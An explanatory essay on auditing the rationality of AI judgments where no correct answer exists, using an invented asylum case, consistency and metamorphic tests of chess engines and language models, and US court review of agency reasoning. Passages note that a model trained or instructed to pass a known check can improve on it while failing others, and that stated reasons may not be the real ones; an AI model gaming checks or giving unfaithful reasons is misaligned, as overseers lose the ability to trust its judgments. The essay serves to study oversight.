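# Auditing the rationality of AI judgments when no ground truth exists

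## Judgments that cannot be checked against an answer

Auditing the rationality of an AI judgment means examining how a system reached a conclusion, and how it fits with the system's other conclusions, when nobody can look up the right answer. Courts face a similar task when they review the work of officials, as do psychologists when they study doctors, auditors or magistrates. The task now arises for large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can read a long file and write a reasoned verdict on it.

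A judgment about an asylum claim can be impossible to check. Suppose a model reads the file of a woman who says militiamen threatened her at home and that she hid with a cousin for five weeks before fleeing abroad. The file contains her interview, a doctor's letter and a report on conditions in her region. The model concludes that she is not credible, mainly on the grounds that someone in real danger would have left at once, and an official refuses the claim. Whether the militiamen came is a matter of fact, but the people who could settle it will never testify, and no later event will show whether the model was right.

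The case is invented, but its features are common. Evans Cameron, Herlihy and Hynie point out that refugee claimants often have no witnesses and few documents. Human adjudicators also often make the model's complaint about the five weeks, though that does not make it a good reason. Evans Cameron's *Risk and the Reasonable Refugee* examined 303 Canadian refusals and found that 63% cited how the claimant had responded to danger. Adjudicators in many countries expect a person at serious risk to flee right away, ask for protection in the first safe country and never return. Evans Cameron reports that scholars object to this expectation because psychological, social and cultural factors regularly lead people to delay.

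Britain's Home Office uses two generative AI tools in every asylum decision, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*. However, Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) reports that the department insists caseworkers, not the tools, make the decisions. Johari (2026) describes a similar push in the European Union, where the European Commission announced a forum in January 2026 to speed up the use of AI across asylum procedures. The EU has postponed the AI Act's binding duties for high-risk systems in asylum determination from August 2026 to December 2027.

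The Home Office's answer depends on a difference between judging and deciding. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) distinguishes a judgment, which is an appraisal of what is happening, what matters and what action the situation calls for, from a decision, which commits someone to that action. An official can therefore make a decision when the judgment behind it came from a machine, and the official's signature on a refusal doesn't show whether that judgment was good.

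The record is all the evidence and argument that the decision-maker had in a case. For the asylum applicant, it is the interview, the letter and the country report. Ground truth is the correct answer to a case, known independently of the judgment being evaluated. The overseer is the person or body responsible for deciding whether others may rely on an AI's judgments, usually across thousands of files. A process check tests how a judgment came about, or how it relates to other judgments, without needing the correct answer.

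### Three ways for an answer to be missing

People say "there is no ground truth" about situations that differ a good deal, and an overseer's options differ with them.

Sometimes an answer exists but nobody can reach it. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin pointed out that we are uncertain whether Richard III murdered the princes in the Tower, yet nobody infers from this that there is no fact of the matter. The same is true of an asylum applicant's credibility. A wrong finding against the applicant is an error with real consequences, but it doesn't show up in any statistics. A document or witness occasionally turns up years later, but these cases can't be used to estimate an error rate, because they are the ones somebody kept investigating and may be quite unlike the rest.

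Forecasts are different because they can eventually be checked. A judgment that a company will default within a year has no ground truth today but will have one in twelve months. Until then, an overseer can only check the process that produced the judgment. Afterward, the overseer can score a batch of such judgments, for instance by checking whether events the model gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time.

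Some forecasts, however, never reach a point where they can be checked. Besides the question of credibility, the asylum file raises the question of whether the applicant would face persecution if she went back. If the state protects her, she stays, and nobody observes what would have happened if she had returned. If the state sends her back, contact with her may be lost. Even a known outcome would settle little, because the legal question is whether she faces a "real risk", and a person can face a real risk and come to no harm.

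The remaining possibility is that no single right answer exists. Lawyers have argued over this for decades, and *No Right Answer?* (Dworkin, 1978) illustrates the dispute with an example. A statute makes "sacrilegious contracts" invalid. Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is split on whether signing on a Sunday is sacrilegious, and hardly any legislator had thought about it. The dispute is over whether the judge must look for the right answer or there is none to find.

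Dworkin thought there might well be a right answer even in hard legal cases. He called a concept such as "valid contract" dispositive, meaning that judges have a duty to decide one way if it applies and the other way if it does not. Lawyers talk as though one or the other must hold. One way to deny this is to say that a third status lies between valid and invalid, as middle age lies between youth and old age. Dworkin replied that lawyers use "not valid" as the plain negation of "valid", and that such concepts are meant to leave no room for a third status. The other way is to say that no third status exists but that neither claim is true in borderline cases, just as it may be a mistake to say either that a man on the edge of middle age is middle-aged or that he is not. Dworkin replied, among other things, that such cases would be very rare in a mature legal system.

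H. L. A. Hart, whose account of law Dworkin was attacking, held that rules have an open texture, which gives judges discretion in borderline cases. The result is "a reasonable compromise between many conflicting interests", a phrase quoted in *Deconstructing Dworkin's 'One-Right-Answer' Thesis* (University of Oxford Faculty of Law, 2024). That essay sides with Hart on the main point. It argues that Dworkin's proof works only if his opponents treat a law's silence about some conduct as equivalent to a statement that the conduct is not a crime, and that they need not do so.

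Neither Dworkin's view nor Hart's gives an overseer a correct answer to check verdicts against, but they differ on what a disagreement between judges shows. If Dworkin is right, two judges who disagree about Tom's contract cannot both be correct, so at least one has made an error. If Hart is right, both may have judged well, and the overseer can ask only that each verdict be defensible and rest on proper reasons.

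Conflicts of value raise the same doubt outside the law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* gives Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. On this argument, neither career is better and they are not equal either. Some philosophers reply that one career is better but we don't know which, and others that "better" is vague in such cases. But if the argument is right, a model that declines to rank the two careers, and still declines after the lawyer gets a small pay rise, has made no logical error. An overseer who took the first refusal to mean that the careers are equal would wrongly record an error.

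Real tasks mix these situations. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) tested language models on a task done by caseworkers in St. Louis, choosing which homeless households get scarce housing. Homelessness services there put the most vulnerable first, whereas medical triage often favours whoever stands to gain most. In an earlier experiment, 458 members of the public made similar choices between pairs of households, and their answers fell into these two styles. No fact about the households shows which priority is correct, but an overseer can still check whether a model applied the one the services had adopted. The tested models did badly on this check because their rankings changed from run to run, differed between models and departed from the official vulnerability scores. The task also involves predicting whether a household will need help again within two years.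 That prediction can be checked later, but only for the kind of help the household actually received.

### Matching the world and reasoning well

The psychologist Kenneth Hammond's distinction between two kinds of standards for judgment helps describe this problem. Correspondence criteria concern accuracy, or whether a judgment matches the world. Coherence criteria concern rationality, or whether a judgment satisfies the rules of logic, probability or some other formal model of good reasoning. A forecaster in a desert who announces a 90% chance of rain and a 10% chance of no rain every morning is coherent but inaccurate.

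*Introduction to the special issue* (Dunwoody, 2009) quotes Hammond's 1996 description of how the two families lead to different research. Correspondence researchers look at how often a judge is right and seldom ask whether the judge's thinking was rational. Coherence researchers set a problem that a standard statistical model can solve, compare the subject's answer with the model's, test the process behind the answer if they can, and then assess its rationality. They can do so even where, in Hammond's words, "no test of empirical accuracy may be available in principle or fact". Such a test is unavailable in fact for the asylum applicant's credibility and, if Hart is right, in principle for Tom's contract.

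Hammond also argued that how rational people look depends on the standard used. They often look irrational by coherence criteria but well adapted to their surroundings by correspondence criteria. There is no obvious reason why this would not apply to AI systems. A model could contradict itself in small ways and still be right more often than a more consistent model, and an overseer who could check only coherence would then prefer the less accurate one.

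How closely coherence tracks correspondence depends on the setting. One paper that Dunwoody introduces, on engineering design, argues that more coherence does not guarantee more correspondence. Another, on aviation, describes coherence as the main route to correspondence in a modern cockpit, where pilots find out the truth by making sure their instruments agree. This works because engineers built the instruments to measure the aircraft's actual height and speed. No comparable engineering ensures that the contents of an asylum file match the facts, so an interview and a country report can agree and both be wrong.

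Polonioli (2015), in *The uses and abuses of the coherence*, complains that researchers have stretched Hammond's terms over the years and caused confusion. Hammond's coherence covers any formal standard of good reasoning, while internal coherence is only agreement among the claims, scores and probabilities that one decision-maker gives about one case. Some process checks don't fit either of Hammond's families very well. Whether the doctor's letter influenced the verdict, for example, depends on what happened inside the process, and we can't determine that from a rule of logic or from the truth about the militiamen.

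### Why the usual stand-ins fail

In asylum law, expert opinion can't replace a missing correct answer because the experts are too divided. *What “Real Risk” Means For AI-Assisted Refugee Status Determination* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) reports that studies link outcomes to the judge's political affiliation, experience and gender, and that scholars speak of a "refugee roulette". It concludes that decisions vary so arbitrarily from one person to the next that there is no ground truth for measuring an AI's performance in this field. A model graded on past decisions could score well by reproducing their prejudices.

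Experts may also be less capable than the system they are grading. Huyen, in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, compares this to a student marking the teacher's solution. Once a model outperforms the specialists at a task, their disagreement with it could mean that either side is wrong. Computer code can still be tested by running it, but there is no equivalent test for a credibility finding.

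Checking how many people agree with a judgment does not help much either, because many people can share one mistake. It also matters who is asked. The models that Pokharel and colleagues tested chose between pairs of households much as lay people had done, but they predicted caseworkers' actual allocations less well than the official scores did, and those scores were not very good predictors themselves. The housing service would have learned little from the general public's approval about whether the models followed its policy.

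That leaves the model's explanation, and explanations have become easy to produce. Huyen observes that anyone can spot a bad book summary if it is gibberish, but that checking a coherent one may mean reading the book. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, coined "Epistemia" for the condition in which plausible language replaces evaluation, so that readers feel they know something that no one has judged. The point holds even for readers who don't share their low opinion of language models. The model that wrote a careful-sounding refusal for the asylum applicant could have written an equally careful-sounding grant from the same file.

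### The checks

An overseer can still examine the judgment itself and compare it with its neighbours. For the asylum file, that comes to six checks:

- Evidence coverage is the share of the material items in the record, the doctor's letter among them, that the judgment took into account.
- Faithfulness is the degree to which the reasons the model states, such as the five-week delay, are the ones that produced its verdict.
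- Internal coherence fails if the model calls the applicant's story consistent on one page and lists its contradictions on the next.
- Consistency across cases means deciding the same file the same way each time, like files alike, and stronger claims no worse than weaker ones, and researchers have built an index of expertise on a similar idea.
- A test for irrelevant factors alters something that, by a standard stated in advance, should not affect the verdict, such as the order of the documents, and counts how often the verdict changes.
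- A comparison of several judges, human or machine, shows how far they agree and whether they got there independently.

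## What a failed or passed check shows

An overseer who runs checks on the asylum file gets a list of passes and failures, and must decide what they imply about the verdict. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) worked out what a failure proves when a check compares several outputs of one model. They start from the fact that we can know how the correct answers to several questions relate without knowing any of the answers. For example, before a football World Cup, nobody knows Argentina's chance of winning, but it can't be higher than its chance of getting through the group stage.

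Call the model f and its inputs x₁, x₂ and so on. P is a relation among the inputs that a person can verify, and Q is a relation among the answers. The rule must be such that whenever P holds among the inputs, Q holds among their correct answers. The model is consistent with the rule if its own outputs behave the same way:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

In the football case, P is the fact that a team must survive the group stage to win the cup, and Q is the requirement that the probability of winning the cup be no higher than the probability of surviving the group stage.

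If a model's outputs violate a rule that the correct answers must satisfy, at least one output is wrong. The violation doesn't show which one, and all of them may be wrong. When the rule requires two numbers to be equal, the gap between them also sets a minimum size for the error. For example, if a model answers 10% to one wording of a question and 60% to an equivalent wording, the two errors add up to at least 50 percentage points, so at least one answer is off by 25 points or more, whatever the correct answer is.

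The overseer could give the model the asylum applicant's documents twice, in different orders. If the model grants asylum in one case and refuses it in the other, one of those verdicts is wrong, but the overseer still doesn't know whether the applicant should be allowed to stay.

The proof works only if a correct answer exists, even if nobody can find it, and Fluri and colleagues state this as an assumption. The question of whether the applicant is credible has a correct answer. The question about Tom's Sunday contract has one only if Dworkin was right that hard legal cases have correct answers, and some conflicts of value may not have one at all.

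### The oracle problem

Software engineers faced the same difficulty earlier. They call a way to judge whether a program's output is right or wrong an "oracle", and the lack of a practical one the "oracle problem". Their usual remedy is metamorphic testing, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, date to 1998. The tester transforms a source input into a follow-up input and checks whether the two outputs have the required relation. For example, a tester who can't work out the square of a very long number can still check that the program returns the same result for x and for −x.

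Fluri and colleagues describe their method as a form of metamorphic testing, applied where the answer is beyond human knowledge and not just hard to obtain. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) says that language models have made the oracle problem worse because their outputs are open-ended and probabilistic. Researchers now use metamorphic testing to look for faults such as invented facts, unfairness and unreliable code. Cho and colleagues collected 191 metamorphic relations for language tasks from 44 papers. The most common type requires the output to stay the same after a change that shouldn't matter, such as a typo or an added irrelevant sentence.

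### Chess, forecasts and legal judgments

Fluri and colleagues first tested their framework on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine that plays better than any human. The engine rates a position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. On a board with no pawns and no castling, rotating or reflecting the position makes no difference to the game, so the rating should not change. The researchers generated 200,000 such positions, applied seven rotations and reflections to each and recorded the largest difference in rating. It was more than 0.05 for 20.2% of the positions, more than 0.25 for 0.6% and more than 0.5 for 0.09%. In their most extreme example, a rotation or reflection changed the player's estimated chance of winning by 69 percentage points.

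They also tested positions from master-level games. In one, the engine put Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. The move allowed White to checkmate, so the engine's estimate fell to zero after it. Increasing the engine's search eightfold reduced failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Random positions are an inefficient way to find rare failures, so the researchers also wrote a genetic algorithm to look for them. It started with 1,000 random boards, selected those whose rating changed most under rotation, swapped pieces between them, altered them at random and repeated the process. Of 50,000 random boards, 0.01% had a rating that changed by more than 0.75 under rotation. The genetic algorithm tested the same number of boards and found changes that large in 0.09% of them, and two further runs found 0.2% and 0.08%.

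The forecasting experiment tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 on 380 questions about future events, in 1,220 variants. The researchers scored each violation from 0 to 1 and called those above 0.2 strong. The table gives the share of tests with a strong violation.

| Check | What the forecasts should satisfy | GPT-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 52.6% | 10.9% |
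| Paraphrasing | Four wordings of one question get the same chance | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Monotonicity | Forecasts for later years move only in the possible direction (a sprint record can't get slower) | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | The chance of A given B, times the chance of B, equals the chance of B given A, times the chance of A | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Language models can give different answers to the same question, so some of these failures could have been due to chance. To find out how many, the researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo each question four times in identical words. Strong violations appeared in 6% of those tests, compared with about 30% when the wording changed.

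Two further experiments concerned law. The first used a small language model that read a list of facts and predicted whether a state had violated the European Convention on Human Rights. Across 500 cases, rewording a randomly chosen fact changed the prediction only when the model had put the probability of a violation close to 50%. The researchers then reworded the fact to which the model gave the most weight. This changed the prediction in half of the cases where the model had predicted no violation, but in only 7% of those where it had predicted one. An overseer who tried only random rewordings would have thought the model much more consistent than it was.

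In the second experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to release suspects on bail, using records from a real American dataset. For each of 1,560 suspects, the researchers made ten altered records, five more serious and five less serious. In 78 cases (5%), the model's answer moved the wrong way, for instance from denying bail to "undecided" after the record got worse. Complete reversals were rare, with three from no to yes and seven from yes to no. The researchers attributed the low rate to the small number of facts in each record (far fewer than in an asylum file), which let the model apply a simple rule.

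### How later models do

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) repeated the rotation test with six language models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used 500 positions without pawns and counted a pair of ratings as consistent if they were within three pawns in value of each other, roughly the worth of a bishop or a knight. No model was consistent on more than 10.6% of pairs.

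The models often declined to rate the rotated board, 1,367 times in total. In 818 of those answers, they said that one side had more than one king. Every board had exactly one king of each colour, so the models had evidently misread the notation. They did much better when the researchers gave them the same position once in chess notation and once in ordinary words. Between 54.2% and 97.4% of each model's pairs were then consistent, with GPT-5.1 scoring highest. Five of the six models answered without reasoning first, and much stronger models have come out since, so these results don't show how well a current model would do with time to think.

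The study also shows how refusals can distort a score. Hu and colleagues could calculate an average difference only for pairs with two ordinary ratings, and just 32 of the 500 pairs qualified for DeepSeek's model. An overseer who looked only at that average would miss most of the failures, so an audit should count refusals and unusable answers separately.

### When a failure is a false alarm

A failed check proves an error only if the rule behind it holds, and Fluri and colleagues chose their bail question with this in mind. Earlier studies had asked whether a suspect would commit another crime within two years. It is conceivable, though unlikely, that beyond some number of offences a further one lowers the real chance of reoffending, so a model whose prediction fell after an extra offence might be right. The researchers instead asked whether the suspect should get bail, since it is much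 harder to defend releasing someone because their record got worse.

Rules about language are harder to get right than rules about numbers. Cho and colleagues examined 967 violations by hand and judged 62% to be real faults. Most of the false alarms came from alterations that changed the input too much or too little. In one, a simulated spelling mistake turned "capital" into "apitpul" in a question about Chile, so a different answer should not count as an error. Other false alarms came from comparing outputs. A model asked how Charles II was related to Charles I can correctly answer "son" one time and "successor" the next.

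Rerunning a failed test doesn't show whether the failure is a real fault or a false alarm. Cho and colleagues ran every failed test ten times in total. Among the failures they had examined by hand, 21% of the real faults and 23% of the false alarms failed all ten times. If a file was altered incorrectly, rerunning the test doesn't correct it, so someone has to read the altered file.

Small differences also need some tolerance. A model that gives a candidate a 48% chance on one run and 50% on the next is not worthless, as Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, point out. They score a violation by the profit that a trader could guarantee by betting against the model's probabilities. If the model gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the score is

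−2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

which is zero when a and b add up to 1. Probabilities of 50% and 60% score about 0.01, which is where the researchers draw the line for a failure. Probabilities of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score nearly 0.06, because the measure is more sensitive close to 0 and 1.

A violation can also be a real error that nobody needs to fix. In 2023 Méndez and colleagues reported that the chess engine Stockfish often rated equivalent positions differently. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, reproduced these results but doubted that the test conditions were realistic. The original tests included many random positions and let the engine look only ten half-moves ahead, which strong players interviewed for the 2025 study called too shallow for any purpose. Searching deeper did not reliably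 reduce violations on the original positions. But with 21,000 positions from real games and a depth of 20, violations of one symmetry rule fell to an average of 3.4% across the tolerances tried, and close to zero when differences of less than about a third of a pawn were ignored.

They traced most of the disagreements to the order in which Stockfish considers its legal moves, which changes when the board is flipped, and concluded that this was a normal feature of the search and not a bug. Two different ratings of equivalent positions still can't both be right. But the engine's users mostly rely on deeper searches of real positions, where the problem largely disappears. An overseer who finds that a model fails on strange, machine-altered asylum files should therefore check whether it also fails on files like the ones it will receive.

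### What a pass is worth

Since failures are sometimes false alarms and passes sometimes miss errors, the value of either depends on how often each happens. Suppose 20% of a model's judgments are unsound, and a check fails 60% of the unsound ones and 5% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 judgments, the results would be:

| | Fail the check | Pass the check | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsound | 120 | 80 | 200 |
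| Sound | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 160 | 840 | 1,000 |

Of the 160 judgments that fail, 120 are unsound, so a failure raises the chance of unsoundness from 20% to 75%. Of the 840 that pass, 80 are unsound, so a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. This is Bayes' rule, which is easier to see in odds. The odds of unsoundness start at 1 to 4. An unsound judgment is twelve times as likely to fail as a sound one (60% against 5%), so a failure raises the odds to 3 to 1. An unsound judgment is about 0.42 times as likely to pass (40% against 95%), so a pass lowers the odds to 2 to 19.

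Eliminating false alarms would hardly make a pass more reassuring. If no sound judgment failed, as in the P-and-Q framework, a failure would prove a judgment unsound. But a judgment that passed would still have a 9.1% chance of being unsound, because the same 80 unsound judgments would get through. A pass becomes reassuring when the check misses fewer unsound judgments. If it caught 95% of them, with the original 5% of false alarms, a judgment that passed would have a 1.3% chance of being unsound.

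A failed check can be weak evidence too, if the model rarely makes unsound judgments. If only 2% of judgments were unsound, 12 unsound and 49 sound judgments out of 1,000 would fail the original check. About four failures in five would be false alarms, so a reviewer who reversed every failed verdict would do more harm than good.

Consistency checks miss many errors because a model can make the same mistake every time. Suppose a model judging asylum claims treats any delay in fleeing as proof of lying, and an applicant waited five weeks to flee. The model will pass checks that reorder her documents, reword her lawyer's account or compare her with others who waited as long, because it will refuse the claim in every case.

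Cho and colleagues measured how often this happens on tasks where they already had the correct answers. They ran 561,267 tests on three models, including GPT-4. The answer to the original input was wrong in roughly 37% of all tests, made up of about 27% where the check passed anyway and about 10% where it failed. Among the tests that passed, the answer was wrong in about 34%, so the researchers learned almost nothing from a pass about whether the answer was correct. Among those that failed, it was wrong in about 48%. That figure understates the value of a failure, since the model may have got the original input right and the altered one wrong.

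Using more checks helps only if they miss different errors. In the worked example, if a second check had the same error rates and its misses were independent of the first check's, passing both would lower the chance that a judgment is unsound to about 4%. If the second check missed the same 80 judgments, the chance would stay at roughly 9.5%. Reordering the documents and rewording the interview would both miss the model's mistake about delay, so passing both is much weaker evidence than passing two independent checks.

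### After many passes

An overseer will usually have results from many trials, and may find no failures. Suppose 300 randomly chosen asylum files all pass the reordering check. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of 300 passes in a row would be (1 − p)^300, which equals 0.05 when p ≈ 0.0099. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%, since a higher rate would have produced 300 passes less than one time in twenty. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts this upper limit at about 3/n after n trials without a failure. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is very close to −3.

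A limit of 1% may still be too high, because a model that handles 50,000 files a year could then have up to 500 whose verdict depends on the order of the documents. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take 3,000 trials without a failure. The limit also applies only to failures of this check. Unsound judgments that pass the check, like the ones based on delay, could be far more common.

The rule also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the cases the overseer cares about. Testing three hundred files from applicants of one nationality, or from the year before a war changed who was fleeing, sets no limit on the failure rate for other applicants or for a new version of the model.

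Even a properly random sample gives little protection against someone who is looking for failures. In the chess experiment, none of the 50,000 random boards produced a difference above 1.0, which by the rule of three puts the rate of such boards below about 0.006%. One run of the genetic algorithm still found one. The two results are compatible because the limit applies to boards drawn at random, and the algorithm searched for large differences. Similarly, people who prepare asylum applications have a strong reason to learn which wordings succeed, so over time the files may come to contain cases that a random sample almost never included.

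Passing a check is weaker evidence of good judgment in general if developers trained or instructed the model to do well on that check. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider the opposite of each question before answering. Strong violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for negation, but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrasing and from 58.8% to 68.6% for Bayes' rule. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that adjusted its answers to satisfy chosen rules, and it became more consistent on those rules but not on others they had held back. An overseer assessing a model's general judgment therefore needs some checks that the model's developer has not seen.

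## How courts review reasoning without deciding who is right

American judges regularly review decisions they have no authority to make themselves. Congress gives federal agencies the power to set car safety standards, approve drugs and award grants, and people harmed by such a decision can challenge it in court. Under section 706(2)(A) of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), a 1946 statute on how agencies must act, the court sets aside any agency action it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious".

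The court works from the agency's explanation and the record, including material that the decision-makers considered only indirectly. Judges don't normally take new evidence. They ask whether the agency examined the relevant data and explained its decision satisfactorily, which includes showing what Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, called a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made". They may not ask which decision would have been best or replace a weak explanation with a better one of their own. But they will uphold an unclear decision if they can reasonably make out the agency's reasoning. When a decision fails, the court usually sends it back to the agency, which may reach the same result again with better reasons.

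### The airbag case

In 1967 the Department of Transportation required seatbelts in all cars, but too few people wore them. The department turned to airbags and automatic seatbelts, which stay attached to the inside of the door. Both are "passive restraints", meaning they protect people who do nothing. Over about 60 rulemaking notices, the department imposed, amended, dropped and reimposed a requirement to install them. The 1977 version let manufacturers choose either device and applied first to large cars, in the 1982 model year. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the agency in charge, estimated that passive restraints could prevent about 12,000 deaths and over 100,000 serious injuries a year.

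NHTSA had expected airbags in 60% of new cars. By 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of them, and owners could detach most of these belts and leave them detached. A new administration had taken office, and the car industry was in trouble. NHTSA withdrew the requirement. It said it could no longer reliably predict even a five-percentage-point rise in belt use, that compliance would cost about $1 billion, and that an expensive rule with little benefit might turn the public against safety measures. State Farm, an insurer, and an insurance trade association sued.

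All nine justices agreed that NHTSA should have considered requiring airbags. Airbags were the obvious alternative if people would detach the belts, and the agency still described them as effective in its own analysis. But it did not discuss requiring them in its statement. Lawyers defending the withdrawal offered reasons in court, such as problems in small cars and public hostility to airbags, but the justices refused to consider these reasons because NHTSA had not given them itself.

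The justices split 5–4 over detachable automatic belts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts used them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. NHTSA discounted the surveys because the cars would not start with the belt undone and their buyers were not typical. The majority left it to the agency's expertise to judge whether the results applied to other drivers. But it found that NHTSA had overlooked a difference between the belts: a driver has to fasten a manual belt on every trip, whereas an automatic belt, once reattached, keeps working until someone detaches it again. Between 20% and 50% of motorists already wore belts some of the time, so inertia might turn many of them into regular users. The majority required NHTSA to address this possibility, without deciding whether it would happen.

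Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the other four justices, thought the agency's explanation on detachable belts was "by no means a model" but adequate. He added that a change of administration is a perfectly reasonable basis for weighing costs and benefits again. The case went back to the agency, and in 1984 the department issued a new rule phasing in passive restraints unless states with two-thirds of the population required seat belt use.

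### Four faults and the checks they resemble

White listed four faults that would normally make an agency's rule arbitrary. Each resembles one of the process checks, though none matches exactly.

| Fault | Nearest process check | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| The agency relied on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider | Irrelevant factors | A court looks for the factor in the explanation and the record. An overseer can change the factor and run the model again. |
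| It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem | Evidence coverage | Coverage is a share of the material items. The court looks for a complete omission, which may be an option and not a piece of evidence. |
| Its explanation runs counter to the evidence | Internal coherence | Coherence compares a judgment's claims with one another. This fault lies between the claims and the record. |
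| The decision is too implausible to put down to a difference in view or to expertise | Comparison of several judges | Agreement among judges is only a rough guide to what is plausible, since they may share a mistake. |

The airbag example shows why coverage is an imperfect match. A model could take every document in the asylum file into account and still never consider temporary protection, even where the law allowed it. NHTSA had to consider airbags because the existing standard already allowed them and the agency had found them effective. White did not require agencies to discuss every conceivable alternative. An overseer testing for omissions likewise needs to decide beforehand which options and evidence matter.

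Implausibility is the only fault that concerns the conclusion itself, and judges come closest to deciding who is right when they review for it. They avoid doing so by asking whether a competent official could have reached the conclusion, a test that rules out very few answers.

### Reasons given at the time

The refusal to hear the lawyers' reasons about airbags goes back to a dispute over a utility company. Its managers had bought preferred stock while the company was reorganising, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them convert that stock on the same terms as other holders. The SEC said that earlier court decisions on fairness required this. In *SEC v. Chenery* (1943), the Supreme Court found that they did not, and it declined to uphold the order on any other ground. The SEC then reached the same result by relying on its own experience and the statute it administered,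 and the Court upheld the new order in 1947.

The Chenery rule suits language models well because they can write a new justification whenever someone asks. An overseer who adopted the rule would store the reasons the model gave with its verdict and ignore any it produced after a complaint.

*FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009) concerned swearing on television. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated a single passing expletive, then decided that even one could be indecent. The Supreme Court upheld the change by five votes to four. An agency must show that it knows it is changing position and give good reasons for the new policy, but it need not prove the new policy better than the old one. It must explain in more detail if the new policy rests on facts that contradict its earlier findings, or if people have relied heavily on the old policy.

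This is a weak test of consistency across cases, because an agency may treat this year's applicants differently from last year's as long as it acknowledges and justifies the change. But a model that grants a claim on Monday and refuses an identical one on Tuesday would usually fail even this test, because its output doesn't acknowledge the change.

Neither rule requires the stated reason to be the real one. That issue came up in *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019). Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross decided to put a citizenship question on the 2020 census and said that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. The Court found that the evidence before him could support adding the question. However, documents showed that Ross had wanted it from early in his term and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Court concluded that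 the stated reason was contrived and sent the decision back.

The census case is the closest this body of law comes to checking faithfulness. Courts seldom go that far because they presume that officials act in good faith and require strong evidence to the contrary before they look beyond the record. A decision can therefore survive review even when its stated reasons played no part in it, if nobody finds evidence of this, such as emails.

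### How demanding the test is now

*The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (Pierce, 2026) shows from recent opinions that the Supreme Court still applies these duties. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), five justices paused a federal plan to cut air pollution in 23 states. They concluded that the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to explain whether the plan still made sense if many of those states dropped out, although commenters had raised the problem.

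A year later, in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments*, all nine justices ruled for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency had rejected millions of applications to sell flavoured e-cigarette products. Carlton Fields' *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* describes this as a mass boilerplate denial. Manufacturers complained that the FDA had changed its evidence requirements without admitting it, but the justices found that it had not done so. The FDA had also told applicants that their marketing plans mattered and then not read them. The justices told a lower court to reconsider whether that error could have changed the outcome.

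Under these decisions, an agency that says nothing about an important problem risks losing in court, while one that addresses it briefly will probably win. Courts defer to agencies on facts and policy, but they have used their own judgment on the meaning of statutes since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).

The test may become weaker. Bolinder (2026) argues that courts must be highly deferential whenever they review a decision for arbitrariness. Pierce wants to keep close scrutiny but concedes that the Court could make a good case for overruling State Farm, since the APA never defines "arbitrary". When Congress passed the APA, the Supreme Court had last ruled on the term in 1935, when it accepted a lawyer's plausible theory as enough to uphold an agency's action. Courts may also decide some cases without examining the agency's reasons. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Emphasizes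 That Threshold Questions Can Reshape Regulatory Litigation* (2026) reports that recent rulings put questions such as whether a court may review the action, and what remedy it may give, ahead of arbitrariness.

### The case for asking less

Jacob Gersen and Adrian Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, argue that courts review agency decisions leniently and should do so. They found that agencies had won 92% of the 64 arbitrariness challenges that the Supreme Court had decided on the merits since its 1982 term. In their view, State Farm is an exception that is wrongly presented in textbooks as the rule. They defend the leniency on the grounds that agencies have limited time, money and information, so a sensible agency will often stop investigating early or accept some inaccuracy. A judge who expects the agency to match an ideal reasoner will condemn choices that were reasonable in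 the circumstances.

The 92% pass rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because the justices choose their cases and agencies that expect review have a reason to explain their decisions better before anyone sues. Also, if nearly every decision passes a test, passing reassures only people who already believe that nearly every decision is sound.

Pierce makes a practical case for closer scrutiny. Congress now rarely passes bipartisan laws, so each new president tries to reverse the last one's policies through agencies or by direct order. If courts demand reasons and evidence, presidents can make only the reversals they can justify.

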